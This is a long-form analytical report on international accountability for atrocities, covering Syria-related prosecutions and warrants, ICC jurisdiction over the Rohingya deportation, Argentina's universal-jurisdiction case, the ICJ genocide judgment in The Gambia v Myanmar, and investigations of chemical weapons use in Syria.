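The IIIM also supplied evidence and a legal analysis for a case against a company, the cement maker Lafarge, while the case was still part of a wider investigation into international crimes. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and several former executives of financing terrorism by paying armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its Syrian plant running. The court fined the company the maximum €1.125 million and gave its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, a six-year sentence.

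### The French warrants for Assad

In November 2023, French investigating judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then still president, over the 2013 sarin attacks near Damascus. The Paris appeal court upheld the warrant in June 2024, reasoning that using chemical weapons could not be part of a president's official functions.

France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, annulled the arrest warrant for Assad on 25 July 2025. It held that a serving head of state has personal immunity from foreign courts, with no exception for the gravity of the crimes. On the same day, in a case about a former governor of Syria's central bank, the court ruled that functional immunity does not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Assad had lost office by then, and within days investigating judges issued a new warrant for him over the sarin attacks.

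French judges have issued other warrants for Assad since his fall. One concerns the 2017 bombing of a house in Deraa that killed Salah Abou Nabout, a French-Syrian citizen. Another concerns the 2012 shelling of a press centre in Homs, which killed the journalists Marie Colvin and Rémi Ochlik. The IIIM has disclosed that it assisted both investigations.

Assad lives in Russia, which shows no sign of surrendering him. France could try him in absentia, as it did Mamlouk. Even so, the legal change mattered, because the 2023 investigation had enough evidence for a warrant, but his immunity was an obstacle that more evidence could not have removed.

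### Why the ICC has jurisdiction over part of the Rohingya case

Myanmar has never joined the ICC, and the Security Council has never referred it. In April 2018 the Court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked the judges to decide whether she could nevertheless investigate the expulsion of the Rohingya. On 6 September a majority of a Pre-Trial Chamber agreed that the Court had jurisdiction. Their argument had four steps:

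1. Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the Court has jurisdiction if "the conduct in question" took place on a member's territory. Bangladesh joined in 2010.
2. Deportation means forcing people across an international border. Forcing them to move within one country is forcible transfer, a different crime. Crossing the border is therefore part of deportation.
3. Article 12 does not require the whole crime to take place in a member state. It is enough if one element of the crime, or part of one, does.
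4. The Rohingya fled from Myanmar into Bangladesh, so part of the alleged deportation took place there.

The third step is the most open to challenge. The soldiers acted in Myanmar, and one could describe the victims' arrival in Bangladesh as a consequence of that conduct. The judges who authorised the investigation in 2019 answered that deportation is incomplete until the victims leave. If people stay despite the violence, the perpetrators have not deported anyone, though they may have committed other crimes. This answer is convincing for deportation but would not work for most crimes.

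Myanmar rejected the 2018 ruling. One of the three judges, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, disagreed with the majority because he thought the Court should not rule on jurisdiction before the prosecutor had brought a concrete case.

The ruling gives the Court jurisdiction over only part of the case. The prosecutor can use killings and rapes committed entirely in Myanmar to show how soldiers drove people out, but cannot charge them as separate crimes. The judges said in 2018 that the same reasoning could cover persecution carried out through deportation. That reasoning does not cover people who fled to another part of Myanmar.

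On 14 November 2019 another Pre-Trial Chamber authorised a full investigation. It allowed the prosecutor to examine crimes connected to the situation if they were committed at least partly in Bangladesh since June 2010, or partly in another member state. The authorisation also covers later crimes. Koumjian reported in September 2026 that more than 154,000 Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh since early 2024.

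Lawyers for Syrian refugees made the same argument in 2019. They asked the prosecutor to investigate the deportation of Syrians to Jordan, which is also a member of the Court, but no investigation followed.

### The application for Min Aung Hlaing's arrest

Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing on 27 November 2024. UN Geneva's *Arrest warrant sought for Myanmar Commander-in-Chief for Rohingya crimes* summarised the allegations, which concern deportation and persecution between 25 August and 31 December 2017. Khan said the evidence included insider testimony and called the IIMM's cooperation essential. He also promised further applications.

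Min Aung Hlaing has since become Myanmar's civilian president. In April 2026 the ICC's spokesperson, Oriane Maillet, told the Burmese news organisation DVB that the judges were still considering the application and that his new office would not protect him. The judges have no deadline, according to DVB's *ICC confirms Min Aung Hlaing presidency grants no immunity from arrest warrant*.

There was still no sign of a warrant on 21 November 2026, when DVB's Burmese-language service (2026) reported that lawyers thought action against the army still required one. The judges had by then had the application for almost two years, and they have not explained the delay. By comparison, ICC judges took less than a month to issue a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023, and six months for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024.

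The ICJ's judgment against Myanmar two days earlier did not fill the gap. AFP's *'Fuelling hatred'* (2026) reported that the judgment repeatedly mentioned Min Aung Hlaing but dealt with the state's responsibility, not his personal guilt.

If the judges issue a warrant, all 125 members of the Court will have a duty to arrest the suspect if he enters their territory. Chad and Nigeria had the same duty when al-Bashir visited, but neither arrested him. The ICC cannot hold a trial in absentia, so for years a warrant might do little except restrict the suspect's travel.

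### Argentina's broader warrants

Argentina can go further because its law recognises universal jurisdiction. In 2019 the Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK (BROUK), a campaign group, petitioned an Argentine court to investigate. The case opened in 2021, and six Rohingya women who had survived the violence later joined it. DVB's *Argentine court issues arrest warrants for 25 Myanmar military leaders* reported that on 13 February 2025 the court issued warrants on accusations of genocide.

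The petition focused on an attack on a Rohingya village in Rathedaung Township on 27 August 2017. Such crimes fall outside the ICC's jurisdiction unless prosecutors can connect them to deportation, but an Argentine prosecutor can pursue the killings themselves.

The warrants named Min Aung Hlaing, his deputy, Soe Win, and two civilians who had been in office in 2017: President Htin Kyaw and the country's de facto leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. In 2021 the army, whose crimes were the subject of the case, overthrew Suu Kyi's government and imprisoned her.

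The Argentine case has not brought a suspect to Buenos Aires. As a serving president, Min Aung Hlaing could also invoke the personal immunity that defeated France's first warrant for Assad, though it would not protect him from an ICC warrant. Maillet welcomed the Argentine case as complementary to the ICC's work, but it could take a change of government in Myanmar for either court to get him into custody.

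### Syria since Assad's fall

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the IIIM gained access to Syria that it had never had before. Its staff first collected evidence in the country at Al-Khatib, the prison at the centre of the Koblenz trials, with help from the Syrian interior and foreign ministries. German prosecutors then received the material for the trial of Fahad A., who is accused of taking part in more than 100 interrogations there. In 2020, investigators could not enter the prison, so the judges in Koblenz had to rely on former detainees and insiders to describe it.

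The IIIM had been waiting for approval to station someone in Damascus. In April 2026 its head, Robert Petit, told the General Assembly that it could send an evidence officer there (IIIM, *General Assembly Briefing on Syria*, 2026). In May it held its first workshop in Syria, on managing information and evidence, and was discussing a cooperation agreement with the government.

Syria's justice minister, Mazhar al-Wais, met IIIM delegations in February and on 19 June. Attal (2026) reported in *Syria, UN justice mechanism discuss legal capacity workshops* that they discussed joint training in criminal investigation and fair trials. The IIIM has also dealt regularly with the National Commission for Transitional Justice, created by presidential decree in 2025 to address crimes under Assad.

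By June, Syrian courts had started their own trials. On 11 August the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus sentenced Assad and his brother Maher to death in absentia for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It also sentenced to death their cousin Atef Najib, who was in court and had run political security in Daraa when the uprising began there. Naharnet's *Former Syrian President Assad sentenced to death in absentia* (2026) described these as the first sentences against Assad or his inner circle since his fall. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted eight defendants. A week after these sentences, the same judge sentenced another cousin, the militia leader Wassim al-Assad, to death.

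Many victims had waited more than a decade for such a verdict. In *Letter from Damascus*, Seif, a Syrian human rights lawyer who had returned after twelve years in exile, thought the trial sent a powerful message about dictatorship but was troubled by the death sentences and doubts about the trial's fairness. Just Security's *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (2026) called the verdict a milestone but objected above all to imposing the death penalty on absent defendants.

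There were also problems with the evidence. SJAC, a Syrian justice organisation, monitored every day of Wassim al-Assad's trial and reported that witnesses had to hurry through their testimony, that the prosecution failed to connect him directly to the crimes, and that his court-appointed lawyer did not defend him adequately. Better case files and trained investigators could have reduced these failures. Syria's penal code also does not expressly cover the full range of international crimes, so the judge had to fit charges such as murder into international categories.

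The death penalty prevents the IIIM from supplying that missing evidence, but some contact continued after the verdict of 11 August. On 19 August, Petit held talks in Damascus with the transitional justice commission. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Syria, international mechanism discuss cooperation on evidence, transitional justice* that the talks covered software, training and the preservation of evidence. The IIIM can thus teach Syrian officials to manage evidence while withholding its own from their prosecutors.

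The human rights lawyer Reed Brody told the Pulitzer Center that the UN institution looking for missing Syrians also has to follow this rule. It would therefore be unable to share information it collects about a victim with a court that executes prisoners.

Syria could open another route by accepting the ICC's jurisdiction. It signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it. Under Article 12(3), a non-member can accept this jurisdiction by declaration, including for past crimes, without a Security Council vote. Khan visited Damascus in January 2025, but Syria does not appear to have made a declaration since.

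A declaration would solve the death penalty problem, because the ICC cannot impose death sentences, but it would not bring Assad back from Russia. It would also let the prosecutor investigate every side, including the armed groups from which Syria's new leaders came. President Ahmed al-Sharaa led one of them, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. The prospect of such an investigation is a plausible reason for the government to prefer its own courts and a commission concerned with its predecessor's crimes. Petit told the General Assembly that victims and Syrian organisations had asked for justice that was not selective.

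### Whether preserving the evidence was worth it

One criticism of investigative mechanisms is that they let governments look active while the people most responsible stay free. The seven recent cases in the IIIM's 2026 bulletin give this some support. Three concern Islamic State or payments to it. The other four concern Assad's forces or allied militias, and the most senior suspect in those four is a colonel. Mamlouk and Hassan received life sentences in France but have not served any of that time there. Najib, who was a brigadier general, did appear in person, but before a court that could sentence him to death.

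Supporters reply that the purpose was always to keep evidence until someone could use it. Petit argues that Assad's fall in December 2024 proved the states that created the IIIM right. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but prosecutors' requests support his view. Since Assad fell, they have asked the IIIM to help find suspects who have left Syria, document crime scenes and copy official records. Assad's ambassador had called the General Assembly's decision to create the IIIM illegal, but Syria's new foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, praised the Assembly for it, as IIIM's *Al Hadath interview with ASG Petit* records.

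It is harder to say how much would have been lost without the IIIM. Petit told the International Bar Association's *The Global Insight interview* that much of the IIIM's roughly 300 terabytes of data came from Syrian organisations and individuals, some of whom died collecting it. Some of that material would have survived anyway, and German prosecutors secured Raslan's conviction almost three years before Assad fell. The IIIM's clearest contribution is probably making scattered material usable in many countries at once. Prosecutors in Paris, for example, could call on an existing analysis of Islamic State's crimes and a witness to explain it.

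The criticism applies better to governments than to the mechanism's staff. In 2016, 105 states voted to create the IIIM, but by January 2026 only 17 jurisdictions had asked for its help. Many of the others may have had no suspects on their territory. Those with suspects could have opened investigations without Russia's or China's consent.

Myanmar has not yet had a comparable political change that would allow the evidence to be used there. The country's military courts convicted seven soldiers for the 2017 murders of ten Rohingya men in the village of Inn Din, but the authorities released them less than a year into their ten-year sentences.

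## The genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice

On 11 November 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty whose members promise to prevent and punish genocide. The Gambia could sue even though the victims were not Gambian and it had suffered no harm itself. The case could go ahead without a Security Council vote and, because it was against a state, without anyone in custody. On 19 November 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide.

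### Consent given in advance

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, but they can do so in a treaty long before any dispute arises. Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets any party to a dispute about the treaty's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" take it to the Court, and expressly includes disputes about a state's responsibility for genocide. Myanmar ratified the Convention in 1956 and did not opt out of Article IX.

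China and the United States have reservations to Article IX, so other states cannot use it to sue them without their consent. Bangladesh, which took in most of the Rohingya refugees, also has a reservation that requires both sides to consent, so it would have needed Myanmar's agreement to bring the case itself.

The Gambia had no such reservation. Its justice minister in 2019, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked as a prosecutor at the international tribunal for Rwanda and met Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. His successor, Dawda Jallow, told the judges in January 2026 that The Gambia had sued "after reviewing credible reports of the most brutal and vicious violations imaginable" (UN News, 2026). The 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation supported the case.

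A state also needs an actual dispute before it can sue. On 11 October 2019 The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note accusing it of breaching the Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia filed its application a month later.

### Whether an uninjured state can sue

Myanmar's preliminary objections (2021) asked the Court to dismiss the case without examining the evidence. Aung San Suu Kyi's government filed them on 20 January 2021, twelve days before the army overthrew it, and the military government then defended them in court. Myanmar argued that:

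- the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which could not sue because it is not a state;
- The Gambia lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because Myanmar had not injured it;
- Myanmar's reservation to Article VIII, which lets members ask UN organs to act against genocide, also kept uninjured states from going to the Court;
- no dispute had existed when The Gambia applied.

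On 22 July 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected all four of Myanmar's objections. It found that The Gambia had sued in its own name, and that an organisation's political support did not change that. It also found that Article VIII concerns the UN's political organs and does not restrict access to the Court. The Court held that The Gambia's public statements and Myanmar's silence about the diplomatic note were enough to establish a dispute.

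The decision on standing mattered most for later cases. The judges started from the Court's 1951 advisory opinion, in which it had said that parties to the Convention have no interests of their own in it and "merely have, one and all, a common interest" in its purposes. Each party therefore owes its duties to all the others, so any party can ask the Court to establish a breach, whether or not it has a connection to the victims. The Court had used similar reasoning in its 2012 judgment in a case Belgium brought against Senegal under the Torture Convention for failing to prosecute Chad's former president, Hissène Habré.

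Allowing only injured states to sue would also leave many victims without anyone able to bring a case, because governments often commit genocide against their own people, and in those cases there may be no injured foreign state.

Myanmar had tried to distinguish a state's right to complain about a breach from its right to take that complaint to court. The distinction can matter in general international law, but it is hard to find in Article IX, which refers to any party to the dispute. Even Claus Kress, the judge Myanmar had appointed for the case, accepted in his *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* (2022) that The Gambia did not need an interest of its own.

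The Court upheld The Gambia's standing by fifteen votes to one. The Chinese judge Xue Hanqin called the case "in essence, a collective lawsuit" in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue* (2022). She worried that a state sued on behalf of an organisation would be at a disadvantage if several judges came from the organisation's member states. JusticeInfo's *ICJ admits genocide case against Myanmar* counted at least four such judges in 2022. Her concern was reasonable, but the final vote gives it little support, because one of the six judges who dissented in 2026 was Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, whose country, Uganda, belongs to the organisation.

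*The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, describes The Gambia's case as the first brought by an uninjured state under the Genocide Convention. South Africa sued Israel under the same convention in December 2023. Canada and the Netherlands had sued Syria under the Torture Convention in June 2023 and obtained interim orders that November. The 2014 veto of the Syrian referral did not prevent their case, but the case was against the state and could not result in prison for any official.

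A case like this needs a treaty with a clause like Article IX of the Genocide Convention. There is no such general treaty on crimes against humanity, although states have agreed to negotiate one. The UN mission had found crimes against humanity in Myanmar as well as grounds to prosecute generals for genocide, but The Gambia could ask the Court to rule only on breaches of the Genocide Convention. The Gambia therefore had to prove the crime with the most demanding test of intent.

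### The interim orders of January 2020

When The Gambia filed the case, it asked for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the rights in dispute until the judges reach a decision. To obtain them, the applicant has to show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

Aung San Suu Kyi led Myanmar's defence in person. At the hearing on 11 December 2019, recorded in the International Court of Justice's *Verbatim Record* (2019), she said the army had been responding to attacks by the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), an armed group. She conceded that soldiers might have used disproportionate force in some cases, but argued that genocidal intent could not be the only explanation for what had happened.

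The Court did not have to settle that question yet. On 23 January 2020 its 17 judges unanimously ordered provisional measures, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* reported. Myanmar had to:

1. take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya on its territory;
2. ensure that its army, and any irregular armed units it directed or supported, did not commit such acts;
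3. prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation;
4. report on its compliance within four months, and every six months after that until the final judgment.

The UN mission's findings had already become useful in court by this point. The judges cited its reports when they considered whether the Rohingya needed protection, and 26 paragraphs of the *Separate Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2020) are about them. "Reasonable grounds to believe" was a good fit for a decision about risk. Five of the six judges who later found the proof of genocide insufficient voted for these measures. (The sixth, Georg Nolte, had not yet joined the Court.)

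### Six years of pleadings

Myanmar filed its last written submission in December 2024, after the Court extended two of its deadlines. Eleven other states intervened to give their views on how the judges should interpret the Convention. In a joint intervention, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that the test for inferring intent should not be so strict that findings of genocide became almost impossible.

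The hearings ran from 12 to 29 January 2026. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness. IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) records that the hearings covered alleged army attacks on several places in northern Rakhine State, including the villages of Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, as well as evidence of a wider pattern.

### How the judges used the UN's evidence

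The judges received the fact-finding mission's work through its published reports and through the IIMM, which had inherited the mission's archive and gone on to collect evidence for criminal courts. The IIMM gave both sides 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports, records of two meetings with military defectors, and an affidavit from its head, Nicholas Koumjian. Some of this material could help Myanmar, such as the analytical report on ARSA's possession and use of weapons.

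In paragraphs 101 to 112 of the judgment, the judges partly accepted Myanmar's objection that the mission had used a lower standard of proof, and they treated the mission's reports with some caution. They placed more trust in the IIMM, giving considerable weight in paragraphs 113 to 120 to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports. Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk! that the IIMM had collected its evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind. The slower work of turning a commission's findings into evidence for prosecutors therefore also helped in a case between states, where no individual was on trial.

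The Court adopted some of the mission's findings almost unchanged. In 2018 the mission had called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative and had counted at least 392 villages that were partly or wholly destroyed. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the Court found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and it put the number of villages at about 392 and the number of people who fled to Bangladesh in 2017 at more than 700,000.

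This reliance on UN investigators was the main difference from the Court's earlier genocide judgments. In 2007 it found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide but had not committed it, and in 2015 it rejected the genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had made against each other. In both cases the judges could use the judgments of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where defence lawyers had challenged the evidence at trial. No criminal court had convicted anyone of genocide against the Rohingya. The Gambia called only three witnesses, so Myanmar's lawyers could not cross-examine most of the people who had given the 40 statements.

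Myanmar had made better evidence harder to obtain by keeping UN investigators out. The International Court of Justice considers this failure to cooperate in paragraphs 128 to 131 of its judgment, as part of its assessment of the evidence. The Court addressed a similar problem in its first case. It said in 1949 that when one state has exclusive control of the territory where the evidence is, the other may make "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", but that those inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. A government cannot defeat a case just by closing its borders, though the standard of proof for genocide remains the same.

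### Proving what Myanmar intended

Besides intent, The Gambia had to prove that acts listed in the Convention were committed against a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. It alleged four kinds: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group, and imposing measures to prevent births.

The Court found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four genocidal acts it alleged. Khaled Elmahmoud explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026) that the evidence did not show that the conditions imposed on the Rohingya could physically destroy a substantial part of the group. Although forced displacement alone is not an act of genocide, the judges accepted that it can cause serious mental harm when it involves, for example, the loss of relatives, the destruction of homes and years without any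 prospect of return.

There was much less disagreement about the violence than about its purpose. The judges found that Myanmar's forces had carried out mass executions of men and boys, committed widespread rape, used extreme violence against children and attacked people fleeing towards Bangladesh, as the journalist Deb Amos reported in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (2026). To decide whether this pattern showed an intent to destroy the group, they looked at four sets of facts:

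- the background, including discriminatory laws, hate speech and earlier military operations;
- whether soldiers had singled out Rohingya villages and victims, and whether the authorities had settled other communities on the cleared land;
- attacks on the foundations of the group, particularly sexual violence and the targeting of children;
- how systematic the operations were and how many people they affected.

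The judges then applied the "only reasonable inference" test, under which The Gambia would lose if the evidence also supported a reasonable explanation that excluded genocidal intent. Myanmar said its forces had been fighting terrorism. The Court accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". Milanovic points out that most victims were already under soldiers' control when they were attacked, so few of the deaths could have been a side effect of fighting.

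The Court declared, by nine votes to six, that it was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population.

### The six dissenters

Sebutinde, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought the army could reasonably be understood as wanting to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively for ARSA's attacks. In their view, The Gambia had therefore not shown that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), their objection went beyond the reliability of the UN's evidence, which they thought would fall short even if every fact in it were proved.

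The argument that the army meant to expel the Rohingya rather than destroy them is a serious one. By the Court's figures, about seventy Rohingya reached Bangladesh for each one killed, and an army trying to destroy a population might be expected to stop it from leaving. But expulsion does not easily explain why soldiers killed children or attacked people who were already leaving. Collective punishment explains more of the cruelty, but it is a less convincing explanation for razing villages and giving the land to others.

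An army can also have more than one purpose, and Mark Klamberg (2026) notes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that all the judges accepted this. Genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference, but it does not have to be the only intent. An army might want to expel most of a population and destroy those it catches, and the first aim would not disprove the second. Klamberg argues that courts should ask whether the evidence supports each alternative and, if so, whether that alternative excludes genocide. This is a better test than counting possible motives, but courts still have to judge the facts, and the judges disagreed about those.

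The Gambia appointed Navi Pillay, a former High Commissioner for Human Rights, as an ad hoc judge for this case, and Myanmar appointed Kress. Pillay was in the majority and Kress in the minority, so the Court's regular judges divided eight to five. If two of the nine judges in the majority had found expulsion or punishment a sufficient explanation, Myanmar would have won on the central question.

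### Did the Court relax its test?

The law formally changed little. The Court kept its requirement of "fully conclusive" evidence, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to reconsider the standard of proof. In his analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic nevertheless finds the majority's assessment of the evidence "substantially more flexible" than in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. He sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority followed the earlier judgments in form but weakened them in practice, though he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

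Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany (2026) are more critical, arguing in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring these categories will not necessarily strengthen the Convention. Part of the concern is that if large-scale expulsion with extreme violence usually supports an inference of genocide, states will have more reason to allege genocide whenever Article IX is the only basis for jurisdiction.

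But a test that almost nobody can meet weakens the Convention. States must prevent and punish genocide, and those duties mean little if courts can recognise the crime only when a government has written down its plan. The majority also considered the killing of children, the sexual violence and the resettlement of the land, along with the expulsion. A future court could give full weight to those facts and still find against an applicant that had proved only displacement.

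### What the Court decided and ordered

*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* gives the separate votes:

| Question | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9 to 6 |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide by others? | Yes | 9 to 6 |
| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11 to 4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws the Convention requires? | Yes | 14 to 1 |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14 to 1 |

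The Court's finding on prevention was that Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined the security forces in the attacks. Milanovic regards the Court's treatment of the duty to prevent genocide as its one clear departure from earlier case law. The finding on punishment won two more votes than the finding of genocide, so at least two judges who dissented on genocide supported it. Myanmar had a poor record of punishing those responsible, and the seven soldiers in the best-known case, convicted of murders at Inn Din, had been released early.

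The Court considered hate speech both as background to genocidal intent and as possible incitement. These are different questions, because a general's speeches can help show what the army intended without directly calling on private citizens to commit genocide.

Myanmar must now investigate everyone reasonably suspected of genocide and, where warranted, prosecute and punish them. It must also pass the missing legislation and guarantee that the crimes will not happen again. Displaced Rohingya must be able to return home safely and voluntarily, whether they fled abroad or within Myanmar. The state must return or replace their property and pay compensation where that is not enough.

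The Court left the amount of compensation to a later phase. Myanmar has two years, until November 2028, to report on the restitution it has made and on the amount and form of the compensation. According to Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the judgment cannot be appealed.

Some of these orders will be difficult to carry out even if the government is willing. By the end of 2024, the Arakan Army, a force drawn mainly from Rakhine State's Buddhist majority, had captured most of northern Rakhine. Myanmar's government must therefore ensure the Rohingya can return safely to places it may not control. The order to investigate also covers the president, Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017.

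In its first reaction, on 20 November, Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The International Commission of Jurists' *Myanmar* (2026) welcomed the judgment but urged that it lead to real accountability and reparations.

### Did the interim orders protect anyone?

The orders of January 2020 had been in force for almost seven years by the time of the judgment, so they offer some evidence of how Myanmar responds to the Court. Myanmar at first complied, at least formally. In April 2020 the president's office told officials and soldiers not to commit genocidal acts or destroy evidence, and in May the government filed its first report. The Court does not publish these reports, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with events.

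In February 2021, the army that The Gambia had accused of genocide seized power in a coup and took control of the government responsible for restraining it. The generals continued to defend the case in The Hague while keeping the IIMM out of the country.

In the final judgment, the Court found that Myanmar had breached the order to preserve evidence. The IIMM's summary of the judgment mentions no breach of the other measures. Bulldozers had already levelled dozens of burned Rohingya villages by early 2018, before the Court issued the order. The Court could not undo that destruction, and by the time it established the later breach, it could do little to recover the lost evidence.

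Nothing on the scale of the 2017 attacks has happened since the order. The order probably had little to do with this, because most of the Rohingya of northern Rakhine had already left and the army was soon fighting a civil war across the country. The order may have made some commanders more careful, but there is no good way to measure that.

Rohingya have continued to suffer serious abuses. From early 2024 the army forced Rohingya men to fight for it against the Arakan Army, while survivors and human rights groups accused the Arakan Army of killing Rohingya civilians. By Koumjian's count, more than 154,000 Rohingya have arrived in Bangladesh since early 2024. They fled more than one armed force, so the figure does not show how many were victims of the Myanmar state, which the Court had ordered to protect them.

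The army's violence elsewhere has also continued, including the air strikes that the IIMM is investigating. Such attacks on other civilians may be war crimes, but they would not breach the 2020 order, which covered only genocidal acts against the Rohingya.

To supervise its provisional measures more closely, the ICJ decided in December 2020 that a committee of three judges would monitor compliance in each case. The judges can ask for information, but they have no inspectors to send to Rakhine State.

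### Back to the Security Council

Article 94 of the UN Charter requires every member to comply with the ICJ's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If Myanmar does not carry out the judgment, Article 94(2) lets The Gambia take the matter to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures. Neither the Rohingya nor the eleven states that intervened can use this procedure, although a Council member could raise the matter in the ordinary way.

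The Gambia did not need Security Council votes to obtain its judgment. The Council does not have to enforce that judgment, and a single veto could stop it from doing so.

The best-known precedent is discouraging. In June 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua invoked Article 94, and in October eleven members of the Council voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then called for compliance by a large majority, but it could not compel payment. Nicaragua gave up its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

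Myanmar has no veto and would depend on China or Russia to block enforcement in the Security Council. Both vetoed a draft resolution on its human rights record in 2007. In February 2020 the Council discussed the ICJ's interim orders in a closed meeting but could not agree on a statement because China and Vietnam objected. But China and Russia abstained in December 2022, when the Council demanded an end to the violence after the coup. They might tolerate a resolution that only urged Myanmar to comply with the judgment, but sanctions to enforce it would be much harder to pass.

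Other governments can act without the Security Council. Two months before the judgment, the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) made recommendations on trade, sanctions, reparations and resolutions in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. Some were for Myanmar's Southeast Asian neighbours, whose trade and diplomatic relations give them more influence than The Gambia has.

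If Myanmar ignores the judgment and a veto blocks the Security Council, governments that want to enforce it can restrict trade or aid on their own where their treaties allow it. It is less clear whether an uninjured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending obligations it owes to Myanmar in order to make it comply. Kress noted in 2022 that the case did not raise that question.

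## Findings on chemical weapons in Syria and what treaty members did with them

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons, but their mandate did not let them name the attacker. Over the next decade, two other teams were allowed to name attackers, and both found the Syrian government responsible for chemical attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the first team's findings, and Russia then ended that team's mandate. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, created the second team and later suspended Syria's voting rights, and no state could veto either decision.

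### What resolution 2118 promised

The United States threatened to bomb Syria after the Ghouta attack, but in September 2013 it agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, gave it a week to list its weapons in detail and until mid-2014 to eliminate them. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made this timetable binding.

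In paragraph 21 the Council decided, "in the event of non-compliance", to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The paragraph did not specify the measures or who would decide whether Syria had complied, so the penalty was not automatic.

The meeting summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) shows that the ministers who voted for the resolution disagreed about how it could be enforced. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that non-compliance would lead to action under Chapter VII. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, stressed that the Council had not adopted the resolution under Chapter VII and that it did not allow coercion. He said violations must be "100 per cent proven". Lavrov's reading was closer to how the resolution worked in practice, because sanctions would require another resolution,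 which Russia could veto.

The resolution still led to the removal of Syria's declared chemicals in 2014 for destruction abroad, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. But in spring 2014, reports began to emerge that helicopters were dropping chlorine on opposition areas. Chlorine has many legal uses, such as treating water, but the Convention bans its use as a weapon. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed that chlorine was being used this way. Like the UN team at Ghouta, the mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible.

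### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

On 7 August 2015 the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) for one year. The Council later extended it for another year. The JIM was to identify the people, groups or governments responsible for chemical attacks "to the greatest extent feasible". It could investigate an incident only after the OPCW's fact-finding mission had determined that a chemical attack had occurred or had likely occurred. Unlike the IIIM, the JIM reported its conclusions publicly to the Security Council.

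Three experts led the JIM and chose its standard of proof, since no earlier investigation of this kind offered a model. In the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016), they defined three levels of evidence:

- overwhelming, meaning highly convincing;
- substantial, meaning very solid;
- sufficient, meaning credible and reliable enough to find that a party was involved.

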